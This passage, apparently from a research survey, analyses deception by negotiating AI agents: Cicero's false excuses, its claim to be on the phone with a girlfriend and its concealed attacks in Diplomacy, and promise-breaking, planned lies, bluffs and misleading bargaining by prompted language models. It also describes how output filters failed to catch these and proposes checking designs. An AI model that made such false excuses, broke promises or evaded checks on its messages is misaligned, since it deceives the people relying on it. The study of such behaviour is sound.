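$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.64.$$

A neighbour who knew Cicero's habits would treat its silence as a warning and defend. The players in Meta's league had no way of knowing those habits, and anyone with five minutes to write to six people might fail to reply for innocent reasons.

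### "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time"

Cicero often began the next turn with this excuse, adding that it would otherwise have changed its orders. According to Zijlstra, it did this particularly when it was still working with a player but had just made a move the player wouldn't like. Players often accepted that it had made an understandable mistake and went on cooperating, while Cicero kept whatever it had gained. The excuse stopped working if Cicero used it several times on the same player.

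According to the excuse, Cicero missed the message and would otherwise have acted on it. Both claims appear to be false in the cases Zijlstra describes, since Cicero had stayed silent because the ally's suggestion was worse for it. The excuse may have been true in other cases, because some suggestions must have arrived too late for Cicero to use. The dialogue model's input did not distinguish these cases. It included the text of the ally's message, but no record of whether the planner had taken that message into account before the deadline.

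An intent lists orders only for current and future turns, so it can't contradict a claim about why Cicero did something last turn. The filters were also poorly suited to catching the excuse. If Cicero now plans to cooperate, an apology makes its planned orders look more likely, so the correspondence filter lets the apology through. The value filter may even favour it, because a forgiving ally is more useful to Cicero.

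One of the 16 nonsense classifiers did assess reasons. To train it, the researchers took the beginnings of human explanations, such as "I moved to the English Channel because...", and had a weaker language model finish them. The classifier learned to distinguish these from explanations written entirely by people. It flagged about 19% of Cicero's messages in the league, one of the highest rates of any classifier. But it tests whether a reason is plausible, so it could miss the excuse, which a person might well have written.

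Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the excuse from human games, where people often give it after a silence. Some of them really have missed a message, and others are covering something up. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the similar example of a player who breaks a commitment and then claims to have typed the order wrong. Relabelling Cicero's training data paired false promises with orders that fitted them but could not correct false excuses, so the dialogue model learned what people say after a silence without learning when it is true.

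Jonathan May complains in Lee, "What it's saying is things a Diplomacy player has said before." The complaint describes Cicero's excuses well but is too sweeping for its promises, which usually matched its orders.

Goff claimed on Reddit, under the MetaAI_Official account, that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, when its plan changed. That can't explain an excuse, because an excuse isn't based on a plan. The excuse was accidental only in the sense that no part of Cicero selected it for being false.

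The excuse also gave Cicero's silence an innocent explanation. Without it, a player who had suffered one surprise attack might have learned to distrust Cicero's silences. Together, the silence and the excuse look like a scheme spread over two turns, although Cicero had no component that planned its conversations from one turn to the next.

This excuse is one of the easiest to check among the false statements that an intent can't catch. The program could have recorded when each message arrived and when the planner last ran, then blocked the excuse whenever the planner had already processed the message.

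### Rivals, reasons and friendship

Wongkamjan and colleagues report that most Diplomacy messages are about past, current and future turns, alliances, or information about other players. A few have nothing to do with the game. An intent can support or contradict only the parts of a message about the sender's and recipient's moves in the current turn or the next few.

One gap is claims about third players. If Cicero tells Italy that Turkey is about to attack, the claim can't be checked against the intent, which contains no Turkish orders. The planner did predict Turkey's orders, so the researchers could have built a check against those predictions. They could also have compared claims about what Turkey said with Cicero's own conversation with Turkey. Cicero's closest check was a classifier trained on messages in which the researchers had swapped one country's name for another. It flagged fewer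 than 1% of messages in the league and was designed to catch mistakes rather than plausible fabrications.

Cicero's dialogue model also came up with the reasons for its proposals itself. In a test game, Cicero played France and one of the researchers played Turkey, and both wanted Tunis. Cicero wrote that it needed Tunis and that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When the researcher called those targets impossible, Cicero listed moves that would lead to Rome and predicted that Austria would then collapse. The researcher replied, "hm, you're right". Anyone can check on the board whether the moves work, but "I need it" is a claim about Cicero's own situation, and the intent contains nothing that would make it true or false. The negotiation was successful, as Bakhtin and colleagues present it, but Cicero could have argued just as freely for a bad proposal.

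Expressions of friendship had even less to do with the plan, and some of Cicero's warmth came from its developers. Diplomacy experts wrote sample opening messages. In one, Austria tells Germany that it always likes to see Germany do well and offers to help. Before Cicero wrote its first message of a game, the program randomly picked two samples addressed to players other than the recipient and inserted them into the conversation history as if Cicero had sent them. The dialogue model then imitated their style. When people compared 121 pairs of messages, they preferred the version written this way 73% of the time.

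Bakhtin and colleagues say that the intents still controlled the substance of these messages. That is true of what the messages said about moves, but Cicero could be equally warm to a player it planned to help and one it planned to attack. Experienced players probably expect this, since people also open politely whatever they are planning.

### The girlfriend and the human player

Cicero's best-known false statement was its excuse for the ten-minute outage, that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* calls this a "bald-faced lie" that may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The paper takes the exchange from Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's researchers.

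Bakhtin and colleagues explain that such statements occur because the dialogue model learned to imitate people in online games, who often talk about their personal lives, earlier games and problems with the website. During a game, the model had no facts about any of these things. Its input didn't mention the outage, so it could have given the true answer only by luck. Training it to be more honest would not have fixed this unless the program also gave it information about what had happened.

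The researchers' remedy was to block roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", which they collected from games between copies of Cicero. In the sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, the list caught 10, or 0.8%. Nobody counted what the list missed, so this figure doesn't show how often Cicero made things up. The list probably missed answers about an absence, since copies of Cicero would have had little reason to ask each other where they had been. The researchers could have added "girlfriend" to catch one of the excuses, but the other can be written with words like "see", "message" and "time", which they could hardly have blocked.

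The girlfriend story depended on a larger false belief, that Cicero was a person, which the researchers chose to allow. The website told users that it took part in AI research and that they could play against AI agents in some kinds of game, but it didn't tell Cicero's 82 opponents that one of the players in their game was a machine.

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for this. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected players who knew it was an AI to treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without conversation, several players said they had tried to identify the AI so that they could attack it. Later games with Cicero support this concern, since players who knew they were facing bots lied to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. In the league, no message during a game suggested that anyone had noticed the AI, though one player voiced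 a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a chat after a game. After the experiment, the researchers told everyone and asked for consent to publish their conversations.

Not telling the other players that Cicero was an AI was a reasonable way to measure its skill, but it prevented them from judging how far to trust it. The excuses worked partly because people who get a late reply imagine a busy human. Everyone assumed Cicero was human, so it didn't have to claim to be, but the girlfriend story amounted to such a claim.

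According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Meta's promotional video implied that Cicero was "fundamentally honest". That description can't apply to what Cicero said about itself. There is less disagreement about disclosure outside research. *AI Deception* recommends laws requiring companies to distinguish AI systems clearly from people, and Bakhtin and colleagues mention mandatory disclosure in commerce and politics as a safeguard against misuse.

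### Why the intents contained only orders

The researchers could have covered some of these statements with a richer intent, but they decided against it because it would have been harder to label, plan and turn into messages. They acknowledge that the simpler intents limited Cicero's control over revealing information, asking questions and explaining its actions.

There may be no good way to label reasons and feelings. The researchers could train a model to infer orders from messages because the game records contain the orders that people played. But no record shows why a player attacked, how they felt about an ally, or whether they were really on the phone. The researchers would have had to assume that every stated reason was true, and the dialogue model would have learned to give whatever reason the program supplied.

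The program would then have needed a true reason to give. Cicero usually chose a move because it had a slightly higher expected score than the alternatives. An honest explanation would be something like "attacking you is worth 0.02 more to me than peace", which few people say in Diplomacy and which would win few allies.

An intent that specified which orders to mention would have been more practical. To hide the move to the Barents Sea, the planner would have had to explicitly choose to write to Russia about Norway and leave out the fleet. The developers could then have seen each omission in a log and prohibited some kinds, although the change by itself would not have made Cicero more open. In the actual design, the dialogue model left things out because it imitated people, who do the same, and no part of the program recorded a decision to hide anything.

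### Discretion or deception

Bakhtin and colleagues say that good communication in Diplomacy "exercises discretion about the information revealed". On this view, Cicero's silence was no more dishonest than a poker player's refusal to show their cards. Diplomacy players neither owe nor expect advance notice of an attack. A lie in the ordinary sense also requires a statement. Even the two conditions for honesty in *AI Deception* apply only to commitments, so a player who has promised nothing can stay silent without failing either.

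The definition of deception in *AI Deception* is broader, because systematically causing false beliefs can count as deception even without a promise. The value filter comes close to meeting it. Bakhtin and colleagues write that in their method "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs", and that the filter selects messages that influence the other player to Cicero's benefit. A message scores higher if it leads the recipient to play orders that suit Cicero, whether the recipient has understood the situation or misread it.

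Wongkamjan and colleagues cite an even wider definition from geopolitics, in which deception means manipulating an adversary's perceptions to gain a strategic advantage. This would cover much of ordinary play in Diplomacy. *We need to talk about Cicero* treats "discretion" as a euphemism, but it regards some deception in such a game as rational and objects mainly to developers calling it something else.

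A message isn't deceptive just because its words were chosen for their effect, since all persuasion involves that. If England proposes to France that they take Belgium together, it chooses its words to get France to cooperate, but France could read England's whole plan and still agree. A surprise attack on Russia is different because it works best if Russia doesn't see it coming.

England is not always responsible for Russia's mistake. Its silence is discretion if it has promised nothing and Russia hasn't asked. Calling it discretion is much less convincing if Russia is relying on an earlier promise of peace, because the silence then maintains a false belief that England created. Asking Russia only about Norway while a fleet heads for the Barents Sea is harder to judge, but it is misleading if it gives Russia the impression that Norway is the whole plan. The excuse about the late message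 was false if Cicero had processed the message in time.

A program can create the same kind of false belief without words. Meta also built Diplodocus, an agent for a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home supply centres, which looked hostile, but then repeatedly supported his units when this served no tactical purpose. He took this as an offer to work together, began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched what he calls "a crippling attack". A message filter could not have prevented this, because Diplodocus sent no messages.

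## Prompted language models that negotiate without a fixed plan

Unlike Cicero, a prompted negotiator needs neither a planner nor a dialogue model trained on human games. It reads the rules and the position as text, then writes both the messages and the orders. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness (a program that runs the game and turns each position into a prompt) that lets general-purpose language models play full Diplomacy without further training. Even models with 24 billion parameters can finish a game, for about a dollar.

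### Messages first, orders afterwards

In each turn, the harness calls the same model several times, first to write messages. The prompt describes the board, the model's goals, its rating of every other power from "enemy" to "ally", and its recent diary entries. In the main benchmark, the players exchange three rounds of messages.

A separate call then prompts the model to summarise the negotiations in its private diary. It should list the moves it has agreed to and say "whether you intend to fulfil them". The last call prompts it for orders.

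This reverses Cicero's sequence. The model sends all its messages before it is prompted to choose orders. It may work out a plan while writing them, but the program doesn't require or record one.

Information passes between the model calls only as text. The summary prompt instructs the model to pass key information "to your future self" because it won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders. The order prompt's template has a slot for the round's messages, so the model may still see some of the conversation, but the diary is meant to pass on the agreements.

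Suppose the model plays England and promises in the first round to support Germany's attack on Sweden. The promise can fail in at least three ways:

- In the third round, Russia makes a better offer and England accepts it. The diary entry mentions only the deal with Russia.
- The diary records the promise to Germany correctly, but the order prompt gives 18 supply centres as the primary objective and adds, "Nothing else will do." The model sends the fleet to the Barents Sea.
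- The model tries to support Germany but writes the order incorrectly. The game engine rejects it, and if a retry also fails, the harness makes the fleet hold.

Germany sees a broken promise each time, though only the second case is clearly a decision to break it.

### A plan in the prompt

Asking the model to plan before it speaks doesn't solve the problem. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six simple games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose its real action. Each step was a separate call to the model, and the prompt for the announcement included the private plan.

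One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs 2 and gives 5 units of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs 8 and gives 10. If $k$ diners order the expensive dish, each diner pays $2 + 1.2k$. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to their share of the bill, whatever the others do. But if all five switch, each diner's enjoyment minus payment is 2, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap dish.

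In a sample prompt, the agent plans to order the expensive dish but announce the cheap one to gain trust. The model call that writes the announcement receives this plan, including the intended lie. Cicero's dialogue model would probably have announced the planned order, because it was trained on orders paired with messages that matched them. A general-purpose model has not learned to match its messages to its plans, so it can use the plan to write a more convincing lie.

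GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in 96.7% of cases in the diner's dilemma but in only 15.3% in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group. Across the six games, Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama had already planned over 90% of their broken announcements privately. In a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements had been planned, so it mostly changed its move after announcing.

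These rates partly reflect the prompts, which told the agents to maximise their outcome and asked separately what they would do and what they would say. A model could easily infer from this that the two may differ. Breaking an announcement also wasn't always selfish. In the diner's dilemma, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. All five Llama agents did this and earned almost the full 3 points each.

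In a companion experiment in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had supposedly announced, rather than letting them choose an announcement, and asked them to act. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The models had not chosen these promises, though, and breaking some of them benefited everyone. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense.

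GPT-5.1 then rated the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations didn't acknowledge breaking from what the model had announced. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly pursuing points without reflection rather than deceiving deliberately. That is plausible, but the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model could have been aware of the promise and not mentioned it. The high rate of planned deception in the other experiment suggests that models often do mention deception when a prompt asks them to plan what to say.

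### How often models broke promises in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues measured broken promises by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, Mistral Small and Qwen3. Each model played eight games as France against other language models. The opponents in the main benchmark were six copies of Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

Two instances of GPT-4o acted as judges. The first read France's messages, picked out promises and sorted them into four types. If a message seemed to contain several promises, the researchers kept the one the judge was most confident about. The second compared each promise with France's next orders to decide whether France had kept it.

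Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average rate of broken promises, at 35.2%, and Kimi K2 the highest, at 51.2%. The rates varied even more by type of promise. The last column below combines the published rates with how often each model made each type.

| Model | Defence promises broken | Neutrality promises broken | Joint-attack promises broken | Support promises broken | Share of all broken promises that were about joint attacks or support |
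|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | about 79% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 66% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 67% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | about 69% |

Kimi K2's overall rate of broken promises is high partly because 47.9% of its promises were about joint attacks, a kind of promise that all four models usually broke. But the mix of promises explains only a small part of its gap with Gemini. If Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

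Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of promises, keeping those that are easy to keep and breaking those that would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that the models forget promises or make mistakes in carrying them out, which would produce the same pattern without any strategy. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires a correct order for the right unit on the right turn.

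### Betrayal, forgetting and failed orders

The harness made support orders especially easy to get wrong. The order prompt listed the ways a model could support its own units, but the model had to work out from the map how it could support another power's units. The researchers report that models rarely used support orders and that the ones they gave were often invalid. The second judge counted "failure to act" as a broken promise, so France could add to the betrayal rate by failing to help an ally by mistake.

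Invalid orders alone can't explain the broken support promises, since the engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders while the models broke at least two-thirds of those promises. Passivity may explain more. Under the original prompt, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, and a unit that holds can't support another.

The definition of a promise was also broad. Under the first judge's instructions, "Let's..." and "We should..." counted as promises, though they are often only suggestions. Conditional offers counted too, but the second judge's instructions didn't cover cases where the other player failed to meet the condition. If France offers support in return for help and Italy refuses to help, France hasn't betrayed anyone by withholding the support.

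The labels are noisy. The researchers checked 50 messages by running GPT-4o at three levels of randomness. The runs agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, which means moderate agreement after allowing for chance. These figures measure how consistent GPT-4o was, not how often it was right.

Broken neutrality promises are the best indicator of deliberate betrayal, because breaking one usually requires moving against the other player or supporting someone else's attack. The rates range from 10.4% for Gemini to 29.9% for Kimi K2. Even these figures may include promises the model had forgotten.

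One of Kimi K2's games shows how hard it is to tell whether a model planned to break an agreement. In autumn 1906, playing as France, it demanded that Italy pull back two armies, and offered in return to move its own army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied. In spring 1908, France attacked Rome from Tuscany. Kimi K2 wrote in its diary that the move "disrupts Italy's southern holdings and prepares for further expansion". The attack was plainly deliberate, but the quoted entry doesn't mention the agreement, so it can't show whether Kimi K2 had meant to break it from the start, decided to later, or no longer took it into account.

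The published betrayal rates combine betrayal, forgetting and technical failures, but the diaries could help sort these cases on a larger scale. An entry that records a promise and a plan to break it points to betrayal, and an entry that omits the promise points to forgetting. If the entry records a plan to keep the promise but the engine rejects the order, the failure was technical.

### Calm messages before an attack

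*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a game in which newer models fight in pairs over a small map that each can see only in part. In a single call each turn, a model submits up to three actions and may add a message to its opponent. The 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, played 54 matches and sent 1,804 messages. Most matches ended when one player launched a nuclear weapon, which first requires building a silo.

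Ricci compared the messages with what the sender did on the same turn:

| Action | Message announced it | Calm or economic message instead |
|---|---|---|
| Building a silo | 14% | 36% |
| Attacking | 22% | 33% |
| Launching a nuclear weapon | 48% | not reported |
| Producing tanks | 41% | not reported |

A player building a silo might write that "peaceful development continues". The game engine doesn't link messages to actions, so models could announce a silo or hide it. Writing messages and actions in the same reply didn't make the messages more open.

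These results don't show that the models lied. A calm message can be true, and the players were enemies in a contest that nearly always had one winner, so neither had reason to expect a warning. Ricci also notes that a model might forget to mention a silo. The counts come from keyword lists, which miss indirect wording. The most suggestive result is that the models announced tanks about three times as often as silos, though building either is a routine action.

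In one match, DeepSeek V4 Pro made what looks like a useful false statement. It told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough to launch, and demanded peace. By Ricci's account, it had 24. GLM 5.2 treated the threat as credible and accepted a draw, the only peace agreement in the 54 matches. Even if DeepSeek had intended to launch as soon as it could, checking its messages against its planned actions would not have caught a false claim about its stockpile.

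Language models playing the party game Among Us used vague language far more often than outright lies. In the game, hidden "impostors" try to eliminate the rest of the crew without being voted out. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2. Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation (vague or noncommittal wording), 2.2% as false statements, and 0.7% as concealment. The concealment category is hard to apply because anything an impostor says short of a confession conceals something.

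Equivocation was more frequent in games where more players were voted out. Milkowski and Weninger attribute this to social pressure, but game length could also explain it, since longer games would have more votes and more talk. No type of deception reliably predicted who won. The experiment used one fairly weak model, and about 98% of statements were suggestions or requests, such as proposing where to look next. It therefore provides little evidence about whether models keep promises, but it suggests that a filter for false statements would miss most of what misleads people.

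Bargaining experiments with stronger models gave similar results. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models haggle over groceries, each with a private limit on the price it would accept. GPT-5.2 rated how honest the better-informed side was about its own limit, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness, even against its own interest). Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 1.0 and GPT-5.5 about 1.2, close to the level defined as "misleading but technically true". In one example, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price.

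This didn't help them. The side that knew less usually got the better deal, because it opened with bolder offers. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, it bargained better but became less honest. The hats-and-books negotiators described earlier changed similarly when Lewis and colleagues rewarded them for their scores.

### How the models' messages differ from people's

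The style of a message can also affect how much its reader trusts it. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, sorted messages by eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. They took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games and asked three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to reply to the last message in each.

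All three models shared fewer personal thoughts and offered less reassurance than people did. Magistral, the largest, came closest to human style, and a model trained mainly to reason about mathematics and code was furthest from it. In the human games, players who discussed moves more or built rapport tended to gain more supply centres, but these correlations were modest and don't show that the messages caused the gains.

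Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the sender had gained supply centres. This brought the models' style closer to people's, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. It could also have taught them to deceive, since some senders may have gained centres by betraying someone they had just reassured. Unlike Cicero's developers, Li and colleagues didn't pair the messages with the orders they implied. The models never submitted orders, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept their word.

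### Whether telling a model to be honest helps

The closest available test, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), varied whether agents had permission to lie. The agents competed for industry and military power while drawing on a shared natural resource. They could declare which attacks they planned for the next turn, and the researchers compared these declarations with what the agents then did. Some agents made deceptive declarations even without permission to lie, and deception was more frequent when they had it. The increase came mainly from bluffs and diversions rather than direct backstabbing.

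The wording of the prompt matters, but withholding permission to lie is weaker than telling an agent to keep its word. A declaration about the next turn can also prove false because the situation has changed. For both reasons, the experiment doesn't show how often agents lie after being told to be honest.

Duffy and colleagues tested the opposite instruction. They put Turkey in a position where every other power considered it an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method. Lying and sincere apology both worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The listeners were all copies of Mistral Small, so other models might be harder to fool.

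None of these experiments compared the same negotiator with and without a direct instruction to keep its promises. *When Agents Lie* leaves for future work the effect of explicit instructions about what announcements mean. An instruction to keep promises could make a large difference, since more aggressive wording in the Diplomacy prompt cut Mistral Small's share of hold orders from 58.9% to 24.1%. The standard Diplomacy prompt told models to "expand aggressively" and didn't ask them to be honest, which probably raised the betrayal rates. But a model would still have to weigh an honesty instruction against the rest of its prompt, and the instruction wouldn't help a model that had forgotten a promise or couldn't write a valid support order.

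### What a fair comparison with Cicero would need

These rates of 35% to 51% are not directly comparable with the 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people that contained a detected broken commitment, because they are shares of promises, and many of Cicero's messages promised nothing. If one in ten of Cicero's messages had contained a promise, 0.8% of messages would mean 8% of promises. Cicero would match even Gemini's 35.2% only if about one message in 44 contained a promise. That seems too few for a game in which most of the talk is about moves, so Cicero was probably more reliable. However, the program that checked Cicero's messages missed some broken commitments and looked for specific moves, while GPT-4o also counted vague proposals.

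The opponents also differed, since Cicero played against people and copies of itself while the prompted models played against other language models. Opponents seem to matter a great deal. Kimi K2 bullied a weak Italy in one game, but in another, playing Turkey, it gave up Constantinople to a Russia run by the stronger model o3. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as Kimi K2 adapting to its opponent's strength. But Kimi K2 also held a much better position in the first game, so these two games can't show whether the opponent's strength explains the difference.

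A fair test would give both agents the same starting positions, opponents and message limits. It would use one method to find promises in all the transcripts, have people check a sample, and report the share of each type of promise that was kept. Running that method on human games would also show what rate is normal. Nobody has published a betrayal rate for human players as measured by the GPT-4o judges, so it is unclear how bad 35% is.

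Even then, Cicero would have an advantage unrelated to honesty, because its planner was far better at choosing sensible, legal orders. To isolate the effect of generating messages from planned moves, researchers would need to give both agents the same planner and language model, and log the plan behind every message.

### What prompted models can say that Cicero couldn't

A prompted negotiator's one real advantage is that it can put almost anything into words. Cicero's intents could not express a condition, a reason or the fact that the plan had changed. Kimi K2's ultimatum to Italy stated what Italy had to do, what France would do in return and what would happen if Italy refused. Kimi K2 later betrayed Italy, but the terms were clear enough for anyone to check.

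Models can also explain their decisions. When GLM 5.2 accepted peace, it told DeepSeek that the uranium threat was credible and that it couldn't reach the silo in time. This fits Ricci's account, in which GLM 5.2 had only 11 units of uranium and no way to launch. Cicero's dialogue model, by contrast, had to make up its reasons.

Prompted models can also keep track of who has kept their word. In *When Agents Lie*, each agent rated the others' trustworthiness after every round and saw its ratings in the next planning prompt. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played the diner's dilemma together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. They still ordered it and earned no more than before, but their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5.

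None of these experiments measured how often a model warns a partner that it is about to break a promise. In the Diplomacy harness, a model would rarely have the chance, because the last round of messages is over before it writes down which agreements it intends to keep.

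## Ways to tie messages to plans in a general-purpose agent

Developers could add the missing link between a prompted negotiator's messages and its plans, but they can't simply copy Cicero's parts, because those depended on Diplomacy. Every plan in that game is a list of legal orders, and a large collection of human games shows how people talk about such plans. Most other negotiations have no standard form for plans and no comparable collection of examples.

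Suppose a language model acts as a company's purchasing agent and negotiates with a supplier over 500 valves. The company will pay up to 100 dollars a valve. The agent plans to offer 90 dollars now and go as high as 100 if the supplier refuses. It has an incentive to write "90 is my maximum", which is false but could save the company up to 5,000 dollars if the supplier believes it.

To prevent this, the agent needs five parts:

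| Part | What Cicero had | What the purchasing agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Planned orders for the sender and the recipient | Planned actions, their conditions, and private facts such as the limit |
| Writer | A dialogue model trained on messages paired with orders | A language model that receives only the parts of the record it may use |
| Reader | The correspondence filter, which compared probabilities | A separate model that lists the claims and promises in a draft, and a program that compares them with the record |
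| Ledger | Nothing beyond the recent conversation | A list of promises that stay open until the agent keeps them, the supplier releases it or they expire |
| Gate | A small bonus for orders that fitted the conversation | A program that blocks an action that breaks a promise, or requires notice first |

Nobody appears to have tested all five together, so the evidence comes from systems that have one or two of them.

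### Facts belong in the record too

If the record contains only the next action, "offer 90", the false sentence passes, because a buyer whose maximum really was 90 might make the same offer. A filter like Cicero's would not flag a conflict, since the sentence makes the planned offer more likely.

Adding the later steps to the record helps, because "go up to 100 if refused" contradicts "90 is my maximum". But a planner that works one step at a time may not have decided on any later steps, and then only the real limit shows that the message is false. The record therefore has to include the limit, along with other facts the agent might misstate, such as competing quotes and deadlines. These facts should come from outside the model where possible. If the company's budget system supplies the limit, the model can't enter 90 to make its message pass. The planned actions are harder to secure, because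 the model writes them and may not intend to carry them out.

The haggling system that He and colleagues built in 2018 shows how a record with too little detail can leave out a false claim. Besides the manager and generator described earlier, the system had a parser that used keywords and prices to reduce each incoming message to a negotiating step. The parser had a category for vague talk about the "highest" or "lowest" price, but only for messages that named no price. If a buyer who was willing to pay more wrote "90 is my maximum", the parser would probably have reduced the message to an offer of 90 and dropped the false claim about the maximum.

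The generator looked for a message a person had written at a similar point in another negotiation, then filled in the new price. Those messages included the original writer's reasons. For example, one buyer in the collection pleads for a discount because of a very sick mother. In a published chat, the program was buying a fitness tracker and told the human seller, "i really need one", although nothing in the negotiating step could make this true.

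The separation helped with bargaining. He and colleagues scored prices so that 1 was the agent's target and 0 was halfway between the two sides' targets. A model that imitated people word by word averaged −0.32 against human partners, while one that imitated their negotiating steps averaged 0.06. Hand-written pricing rules raised this to 0.23, with agreement in 75% of chats. When the researchers trained the manager purely for profit, it got its target price whenever it made a deal, but it would not compromise on price and reached agreement in only 22% of chats. They didn't measure honesty in any version.

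### A writer that doesn't know the strategy

Some later systems do not separate planning from writing. In *AgreeMate* (2024), one language model both chooses the negotiating step and writes the message. This is simpler to build, but the model writing the message also has access to the strategy behind it.

That information can do harm. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, for example, the prompt for an announcement could include a plan to lie. A prompt containing only "offer 90" gives the writer no such plan to follow.

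*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, contains a writer of nearly this kind. A program sets the simulated opponent's action and price, and a language model puts them into words. The model's prompt requires it to repeat the exact price and includes the instruction "do not introduce new information". The model also receives a cue about strategy, which should be removed in a version meant to keep agents honest.

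A separate planner does not by itself keep an agent honest. *PieArena* (2026) uses a private planning module that is prompted to use "strategic anchoring", which means opening with a demanding offer to leave room for concessions. The module is also prompted to choose selective reasons that make the agent more credible. None of the listed rules requires those reasons to be true, so a message that follows the plan faithfully may still mislead the other side.

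It is probably better to hide the limit from the writer and rely on the reader to catch any maximum the writer invents. A writer that is given the limit can reveal it through small changes in tone that no check would catch. A writer without it may produce "90 is my maximum" only because buyers often write such things, much as Cicero's dialogue model picked up its excuses, but an invented maximum is easier to detect.

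### Comparing the draft with the record

The reader lists the claims and promises in the draft before anything reaches the supplier. It shouldn't see the record while doing this, or it might interpret an ambiguous sentence in whatever way makes it true. A program then compares the list with the full record, including the limit.

| Draft | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I can offer 90." | Sent | It matches the planned action |
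| "90 is my maximum." | Blocked | The limit is 100 |
| "90 is my final offer." | Blocked | The plan allows a higher offer |
| "I can't go above 100." | Blocked | It is true, but the limit is confidential |
| "Another supplier has quoted 88." | Blocked | The record contains no such quote |
| "90 is already a stretch for us." | Sent back for rewriting | Nothing in the record can confirm it |
| "I don't discuss limits. My offer is 90." | Sent | It makes no claim about the limit |
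| "Confirm delivery by 1 June and I'll pay 95." | Sent if the planner approves | It makes a new promise, which goes on the ledger |

The offer of 90 may still lead the supplier to guess that the limit is close to 90. Any offer below the limit can do that, and suppliers expect it.

The best measurements of such a reader come from research on a different problem, chatbots that promise things they can't do, such as sending a reminder tomorrow when they run only if the user writes to them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a detector that extracts promises without seeing which tools the chatbot has. Fixed rules then determine whether the chatbot could keep each promise.

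Measured against human labels, the full checker caught 92% of the failures, but only 69% of its alarms were correct. Half of the labelled replies were drawn from those the checker had picked out as containing a promise or a false claim. Such replies are rarer in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the alarms there would probably be false.

When the checker flagged a reply, the researchers had the same chatbot rewrite it. Without tools, four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies, and rewriting cut this to about 3%. With a scheduling tool, rewriting cut failures from 14.8% to about 2% and raised needless refusals by less than one percentage point. A written instruction never to promise unscheduled actions was almost as effective without tools, but with the scheduler it cut failures by only 4.4 points and raised needless refusals by 8.8. These results may overstate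 how well rewriting works, because the checker that triggered the rewrites also scored them. A rewrite that still made a false promise, but in wording the checker missed, would have counted as a success.

Simple parsers make a different kind of error. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, placed a checking program between two bargaining agents. In 30 free-form negotiations without the program, three seemed to have failed. The researchers read the transcripts and found that two of these had ended in agreement, in a format their parser didn't recognise. In another test, the parser took the first number in a reply as the bid, when the real bid was the last number.

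The remedy was to put the binding terms in fixed fields. With structured offers, both models tested reached a deal every time. Checking the messages as well made the results more consistent, roughly halving their spread in the smaller model, but had little effect on the average. The program enforced the format and the bargaining rules but didn't check whether what the agents wrote was true.

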